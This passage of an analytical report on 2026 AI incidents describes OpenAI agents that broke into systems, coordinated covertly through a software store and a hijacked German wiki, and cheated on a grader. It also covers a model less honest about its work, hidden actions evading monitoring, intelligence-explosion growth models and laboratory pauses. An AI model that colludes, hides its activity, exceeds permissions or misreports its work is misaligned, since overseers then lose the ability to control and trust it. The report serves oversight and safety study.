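The drop has other explanations. Many ordinary members stopped at the same time as the coordinators, so activity would have fallen even if the coordinators had been unimportant. The attack had also produced little that helped with the grader. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs, because none of the agents had discussed many of them running out of budget at the same time, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face's lockout came later, so it can't explain the drop.

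The remaining agents' next actions suggest that coordinators were useful but replaceable. On 13 July another agent became an important coordinator, and the group returned to OpenAI's software store and gained administrator access to it. Later, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents' work could therefore continue without them. Settling how much the group depended on its coordinators would require removing them while leaving the other agents running.

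PHASEONE[big] influenced the group but could not fully set its direction or stop it. An agent can evidently gain that kind of influence without anyone appointing it, just by arriving with a large budget and good notes.

The incident still falls short of a full loss of control without a controller, because OpenAI owned all of the agents and could stop them. An alert on 19 July led its staff to begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, when the message board was almost 11 days old. OpenAI did not end all work with the main research model until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version of a model from the same family that staff had only just identified. If the agents on the board had belonged to many owners, each owner could have stopped only its own, even with full information.

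### The German wiki

Another group of OpenAI agents had already used a public website in a similar way. They took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming, to trade answers and advice on cheating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, so leaving answers for one another saved time (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

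The agents began posting on the public wiki on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting pages. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. When they noticed the deletions, they made backup copies. According to tbreak, the researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts in total, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. The posts appeared under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), but an agent can use more than one name, so the number of agents is uncertain.

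Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and resumed only for a short burst on 1 and 2 July. The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who later uncovered the episode, infer that OpenAI employees noticed the agents and shut them down. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI saw agents organising themselves more than two weeks before the July message board began.

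The public learned about the wiki only through outside researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the Nightingale researchers searched for other places where agents might have left messages and found the wiki in late August. They published their findings on 4 September. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, but Nolan notes that the company didn't say when it had first known about it.

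Fortune (2026) soon reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of those finds were only a handful of posts, and few pointed to a particular company. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) objects in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the site's operator, not OpenAI, once again discovered the problem.

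### Why the early signals did not lead to a halt

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem several times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
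| 5 July | An outage, and signs that somebody had gained administrator access to the store | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in the store | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day |

The explanation for these decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI, because it excluded its own response from the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI criticising it for dictating the terms of the review and providing data on only one week. Wijk and colleagues' formal scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of their evidence came from the last week.

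According to OpenAI, incident responders hadn't understood by early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Staff treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure. They removed the shared credentials, fixed the vulnerability and rebuilt the store, which also deleted the old messages. The repair was sensible, but staff assumed that the problem was the store rather than the agents.

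The agents had learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch and for communicating through improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common over time. The model had also trained while the earlier message board existed. Rebuilding the store couldn't remove what the model had learned, and agents created a new board on 8 July, the day after the tests restarted.

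This is a second feedback loop, much slower than the one on the message board. When an agent finds a shortcut and earns a reward for it, training makes similar shortcuts more likely in later agents. OpenAI ran the training, so it was well placed to interrupt this loop, but only if somebody noticed that the training was rewarding shortcuts.

OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had focused it mainly on staff's coding work rather than on research runs. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

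OpenAI also seems to have had no agreed rule that unauthorised communication alone justified stopping a run. The signals went to people who were each deciding about one test or one server, and each decision looked reasonable on its own. Knight Capital's staff had similarly received 97 error messages that nobody treated as alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company now plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a trigger for escalation.

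### How far the lessons reach

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had turned off some of its monitoring and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. In its later experiments, adding the instructions and software that customers normally use cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These results are preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in them, but they suggest that an ordinary customer's agents would be much less likely to behave this way. They are less reassuring about AI laboratories, because OpenAI acknowledges that research runs often lack the safeguards in its products.

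Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, draws four lessons from this incident and two others:

1. A group of agents may be unsafe even if each member is safe.
2. Copies of a model can go wrong together when they face the same situation.
3. Groups that escape control will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents.
4. Training agents to cooperate makes collusion more likely, while training them to compete makes conflict more likely.

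A 2025 spying campaign, another of Anderson's cases, supports the first lesson better than the Hugging Face attack does, because many of the agents in that attack were already trying to cheat before they met. In the spying campaign, a hacking group divided the work into tasks that looked harmless separately and gave them to different Claude agents. The agents' individual refusals and monitoring failed to catch the campaign as a whole.

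The second lesson has much stronger support, because hundreds of agents shared the same false belief about the grader and then joined the same attack. Anderson therefore recommends that the model monitoring a group come from a different family than the agents it watches. The METR and Redwood investigators had to worry about this when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

In support of the third lesson, Anderson argues that an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, and so more likely to recruit others, and that groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. Anderson admits that the evidence is mixed, because the OpenAI agents' goal was never much more than to pass their test. Their methods still became far more ambitious, from asking for help to breaking into another company, so a group can evidently do serious damage without an ambitious goal.

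The fourth lesson may be the hardest to act on. OpenAI believes its agents learned to use improvised channels partly because it had trained them to work together through an official one, where cooperation was useful. Training agents to ignore one another would remove that benefit and could leave them less able to settle disputes like the one in Anthropic's translation experiment, where agents with incompatible instructions attacked each other's work. Anderson expects AI companies to train agents to work together more, and in larger groups, as they prepare them for bigger tasks.

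## Automated AI research spread over many laboratories

One of those bigger tasks is AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research division were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a person put in. Other laboratories are automating their research too, and nobody directs them all. Whether this process could speed itself up without a coordinator depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how easily improvements spread between laboratories.

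### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's figure measures running time, so eight hours an agent spends on a bad idea count as a full workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed and that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI nonetheless believes it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

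Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* looks instead at the share of research that AI carries out. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how each type of task got done, and a separate copy of Claude rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. No type of task was fully autonomous. Because Anthropic's own model did the rating, the exact share could easily be wrong, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

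Google has given less detail. It says that its staff use AI to varying degrees in almost all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas, as quoted by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Developers outside the leading companies can run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. An open project could therefore give many volunteers' agents the same training problem and let them share whatever worked.

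Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar experiment with agents that the company owned. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings on an open safety problem, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, which a university department could afford. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

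### More code and faster progress

By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

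Even a real fourfold productivity gain would not make AI improve four times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or about fortyfold if the staff's estimates were right.

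METR, whose staff had helped investigate the OpenAI agents, then tried to measure progress directly. The equivalent of two and a half people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

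The estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores that has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80%.

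That fits Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's. A fortyfold gain would be hard to reconcile with agents that so often need help on half-day tasks. The evidence is limited because it comes from one company and mostly from problems with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative.

### Who designs the better experiment?

Anthropic says that people still have an advantage in judgement, such as choosing problems and recognising dead ends. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability by giving models eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single AI chip for at most 40 hours of computing.

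For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

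The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If open models also lag by four months on this measure, they are about two and a half times less efficient than the leading models, but still ahead of what the leading companies had at the start of the year.

Although the models were reaching the experts' level sooner, the quality of their final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated a run.

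None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human submissions didn't either, so the lack of invention isn't specific to the models. Most of the stronger entries combined methods others had published.

Real research is also less well defined than these tests. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which is hard to score even among people. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between safety proposals and estimated that other researchers would agree with the answers only 77% of the time.

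### When research speeds itself up

A simple growth model shows what would follow if AI did all the research. Let *C* be the amount of compute and *A* the software efficiency, meaning how much AI research work each unit of compute supports. The automated workforce is then *AC*. Economists who study innovation use a formula of this kind:

growth rate of *A* = *c*(*AC*)^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. λ measures how well parallel work adds up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for each other. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Collecting the powers of *A* gives

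growth rate of *A* = *cC*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth gets faster as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1. With λ = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 7% faster if β = 0.4 and about 7% slower if β = 0.6.

The ratio *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If a laboratory doubles its human staff, growth in efficiency first speeds up by a factor of 2^λ, then slows as ideas get harder to find. By the time growth returns to its old rate, efficiency has doubled *r* times. If the researchers are programs, each of those doublings also doubles the workforce, which produces another *r* doublings.

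So *r* is the gain of this loop, counted in doublings. If *r* is below 1, doubling the compute once leads to a limited number of extra doublings of efficiency before growth returns to its old rate. If *r* is 1 or above, there is no such limit in the model. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses a simpler formula in which AI improves in proportion to its current ability, which is the case where *r* is exactly 1 and growth is steady.

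### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for years, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so it is easier to estimate than λ or β separately. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

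Averaging the three central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for software that trains models. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and progress ends up more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes full automation and no other obstacle. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from AI are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, their term for such a sudden acceleration, but are probably approaching it.

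A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter" and uses values below 1 to represent researchers duplicating each other's work. One likely reason for the high estimate is that compute grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case *r* is too high as well.

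Most estimates could also err in the opposite direction, because they ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which could mislead in either direction. An *r* slightly above 1 seems a reasonable central guess, but a value below 1 would not be surprising.

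Jaffe and Sherburn show how sensitive forecasts are to such inputs. When they put TasteVal's recent trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would cause runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that performance improves as quickly on large-scale research as on their one-chip tasks.

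### Ten laboratories instead of one

Now divide the compute equally among *N* laboratories, with nobody in charge of them all. Suppose first that they share every improvement at once and never duplicate one another's work. Each contributes (1/*N*)^λ of what a single laboratory with all the compute would have achieved, and there are *N* contributions, so the total is

*N* × (1/*N*)^λ = *N*^(1 − λ)

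If the laboratories share nothing, each has only its own contribution, and its growth rate is multiplied by *N*^(−λ). The table gives the speed of ten laboratories relative to a single laboratory that starts at the same efficiency.

| λ | Everything shared, no duplication | Nothing shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In every row, splitting the research among laboratories multiplies the growth rate by a constant but does not change the exponent λ − β, so the threshold is still *r* = 1. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up without a coordinator, whether the research is done in one laboratory or ten.

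This calculation is only an illustration, and its figure of 3.2 is probably too high. If ten separate teams made three times as much progress as one large one, a single company could divide its staff into ten teams and get the same benefit. Separate companies gain only if they try more varied ideas than teams in one company would. With λ = 0.5, ten laboratories match a single large one if about a third of their combined work is new to the others. The TasteVal results suggest that their work would overlap a lot, since agents that read the same papers and combine the same published methods will often have the same idea.

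The unchanged threshold also does not determine how much time people would have. Suppose the 17 months Chan and colleagues calculated applied to a single laboratory holding all the compute. With λ = 1.40, ten laboratories that shared everything would take about three and a half years to reach the same point, and ten that shared nothing would take about 36. Over 36 years, almost everything the model holds fixed would change. Real laboratories are also unequal. If they share nothing, the leader's speed depends on its own share of the compute. With λ = 0.5, a leader with half the compute would move at 71% of the speed of a laboratory with all of it.

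The model's other large assumption is full automation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, because people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. If agents did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this kind of bottleneck as shrinking, because better AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A loop that is weak today could therefore strengthen without anyone deciding to strengthen it.

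### Are experiments limited by compute?

A million automated researchers may not achieve much if they have to queue for the same chips. The growth formula treats better software and more compute as equally useful, because only their product *AC* matters. Suppose instead that progress depends on the number of experiments, and that only compute determines that number. Then the formula becomes

growth rate of *A* = *cC*^λ × *A*^(−β)

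With a fixed amount of compute, growth then slows as *A* rises, no matter how good the researchers are. Progress could continue only about as fast as companies added chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour could replace compute. In their main analysis the two were strong substitutes, which would allow research to accelerate without many more chips. But this result depends on whether useful experiments must be as large as the models that companies release. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same data that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software alone can't drive an intelligence explosion. More efficient software doesn't remove that limit, because it makes the largest runs bigger along with the experiments.

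TasteVal offers some evidence that thinking can replace computing. Jaffe and Sherburn made one model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer while it waited for experiments to finish. It began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning a failing run. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute, but the confidence interval included the possibility of no improvement. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result has less need to run it, and another test had models predict the scores of experiments that had already run. The best models were about halfway between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation would allow.

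Still, all of those tasks fitted on one chip, and Anthropic's supervision method worked well in small experiments but not cleanly at full size. Some delays have little to do with the number of researchers. A large training run can take three months or more, though companies can keep improving an existing model in the meantime. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

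If experiments do have to be large, dividing the compute could change the threshold after all. A laboratory too small to run a useful experiment would make no progress, whatever *r* was. Ten such laboratories might achieve nothing even if one laboratory with all their chips could start a self-sustaining loop. Whether research can escalate in many places at once depends heavily on how much laboratories can learn about large models from small experiments, which nobody has settled.

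### How improvements travel

Published papers are the most open channel between laboratories. The agents in TasteVal had internet access, and the stronger submissions usually combined pieces of published work. When one laboratory describes a method in a paper, every other laboratory's agents can read it the same day and start testing it. If more than one laboratory finds that the method works, their models improve in the same way without the laboratories having spoken to each other.

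Open weights give other groups more than a published description does, because they contain the result of the training. A group that could never afford to train a leading model can run an open one that nearly matched the leading models of a few months ago and use it for research, and whoever released the weights can't take them back.

A model can also gain skills by training on another model's answers. Lermen cites work by Kaunismaa and colleagues in which open models gained dangerous chemistry skills from training on a leading model's chemistry answers, even though the leading model had safeguards. Research skills might spread in a similar way, although chemistry answers are much easier to collect than the judgement behind a long project.

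Companies try to keep their best methods secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy moves the industry toward the right-hand column of the table, where each laboratory has to make its own discoveries. It also prevents outsiders from judging how fast the leading laboratories are progressing.

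People also carry knowledge between laboratories. The experts whom Jaffe and Sherburn recruited had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and elsewhere, and applied that experience to tasks written by a different organisation. A researcher who changes jobs may leave the code behind but still remember which ideas failed. This kind of transfer may matter less as agents do more of the work, because an agent's notes stay with the company that owns it.

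Competition links the behavior of laboratories even when no information leaks between them. A laboratory can see from a rival's products that the rival is pulling ahead, and that is enough reason to speed up. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect rivalry to push companies to automate as quickly as they can, even if the companies consider the effects undesirable. Their paper, *When AI Builds AI*, reports on a July 2025 workshop with researchers, officials and AI company staff. The trading-speed race worked in much the same way.

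Papers and competition are probably enough to keep the leading laboratories moving in roughly the same direction. But this sharing is much slower and less complete than the instant, complete sharing in the table's middle column. The four-month lag of open models is one rough measure of the delay.

### The case that a few firms hold the reins

Automation could also concentrate research. At present a company needs thousands of skilled people, who can leave for a rival. Once agents do the work, it mainly needs chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. An agent uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a day, so OpenAI's chips could support some 20 million automated researchers. This estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than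 today's models. Even the low end, 2 million, far exceeds the number of people any laboratory employs.

Faster progress would also make a lead harder to close. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a competitor four months behind has slightly less than a twofold disadvantage. If progress were ten times faster, the same four-month delay would mean an almost 500-fold disadvantage. Agents might shorten the delay by copying methods faster, but only if the leader publishes them. Toner and colleagues point out that companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a large acceleration could happen in secret. The process could then become concentrated in one laboratory even if it started in many.

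On this view, somebody is in control, and the more familiar danger of a company or government seizing power deserves more attention than a drift that nobody chose. The companies have real control over their own research. OpenAI says people there still set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to continue. When it found in July that agents had broken into its research systems, it shut down part of its training software, and training fell sharply.

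In August OpenAI put further security restrictions on its new model, Astra. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what had been freed, so total activity barely changed. According to OpenAI, this happened because compute remains valuable and researchers find other uses for it. Restricting one company could plausibly have a similar effect across an industry, with most of the work moving to other companies.

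Control also requires knowing what the agents are doing. Lermen calculates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could get through about 100 million words. Anthropic already relies on automatic filters for this reason. In August its real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and people see the 50 or so it ranks as most urgent, according to IT之家. The people in charge therefore see very little of the research directly, though this may be a sensible use of scarce attention.

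Laboratories may also disagree about when to worry. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The ability to do the most advanced research is therefore more concentrated than dispersed today, and it will remain so if experiments need a lot of compute. This doesn't mean that anyone controls the whole process. Similarly, six firms won most of the trading races in London, but none of them could end the racing. Each leading laboratory can pause its own agents, but it can't stop its rivals' agents or withdraw the methods and models it has already published. If one laboratory got far enough ahead to direct the others, the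 lack of a controller would no longer be the problem.

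## The attempts to slow down in the autumn of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Their decisions are the closest thing so far to a test of whether competing laboratories can slow down. The test is rough because each company mostly judged for itself when it was safe to restart, and outsiders can't see how much training its rivals did in the meantime.

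### What stopped and when it restarted

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned run, as evidence grew that a forthcoming model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller runs and work on customer products continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

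The next pause came four weeks later, when OpenAI halted training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press, 2026). The company later attributed the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, Reuters reported three weeks later in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

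On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was almost ready. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would instead work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

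In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from an enormous body of data, for its next generation of models. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

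| What stopped | When | Restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | After the July attack | Two weeks later |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Late September | 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | None, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
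| Anthropic's pretraining of its next generation | November | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's general releases of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | When its misuse filters improve |

### What OpenAI gained from the time

The first pause seems to have helped. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had been taking in July, and added bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, took the bait in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so a model that behaves well on it may still behave badly in a new situation.

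Later events suggest that the pause was too short. In August OpenAI had announced new controls to isolate risky work from the internet, but within a month of restarting the large run, one of its research models got online anyway. OpenAI had also praised Astra for staying within the limits of its tasks, but GPT-6.1 Astra then got worse in this area and one other. OpenAI's testing caught this decline before release, but the company had resumed training before it could reliably keep a model off the internet or carry good behaviour over from one model to the next.

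OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that, in a review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters notes that neither organisation had checked the fixes.

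A more basic difficulty for outsiders is that a company may stop for reasons other than safety. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai, covering OpenAI's August pause, quoted online commenters who wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and the cancelled model had reportedly been better than earlier ones at difficult tasks and at writing. Still, an outsider who can't tell a safety pause from a failed run also can't tell whether a rival has really stopped, so competitors can't safely match a pause based on an announcement alone.

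Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as some bank regulators work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since started.

### The price of stopping alone

Some of the costs were small. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, at most about a quarter of one per cent of the $6.7 billion in revenue that Yicai reports for April to June. Monitoring is a larger, continuing cost, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models.

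Lost time is harder to price. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume for the recent past, a rival that keeps working gains a factor of

2^(1.4/4.5) ≈ 1.24

over those six weeks (1.4 months), or about 24%. If progress were ten times faster, the same six weeks would be worth more than an eightfold gain. This overstates Anthropic's loss, because it has delayed only one stage of training and its other research continues. But it does show why a pause becomes harder to afford as research speeds up, which is also when a pause would be most useful.

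The rivals kept working. While OpenAI had its largest run on hold in August, Anthropic publicly argued that it didn't need a pause of its own. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its delay. Neither is evidence that anyone sped up because a competitor had stopped. Within OpenAI, other models took up most of the computing power that the restrictions on Astra freed in August, but no comparable figures exist for the whole industry.

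Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone benefits whoever is ahead, and Karpf is right to be wary of an industry that sets its own pace. Anthropic's later delay is harder to explain as self-interest, because it applies only to Anthropic and gives up part of its lead.

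### Could one company stop for longer?

OpenAI stopped training twice in three months and then gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks. It did so although it had less revenue than Anthropic and its investors, according to Yicai, were impatient for it to catch up. This is good evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. Stopping also did not make things worse for those that continued, whereas in August 2007 each fund that pulled out added to the losses of those that stayed.

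However, every stop left a lot running, and the two completed training pauses were short. It is less clear that competition was the reason. OpenAI says it restarted when its new safeguards were ready, and a company with no competitors could also misjudge whether they were. Still, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

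Six weeks, about a ninth of a year, is much less time than the companies say they need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, provided that researchers use it to make models safer. The events of 2026 show that one company can stop for a few weeks at its own expense. No company has yet tried to stop alone for a year, and Amodei doesn't propose it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

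### A two-week wait after each model

Anthropic is also trying a more modest measure than a pause. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. It adopted the rule a few weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

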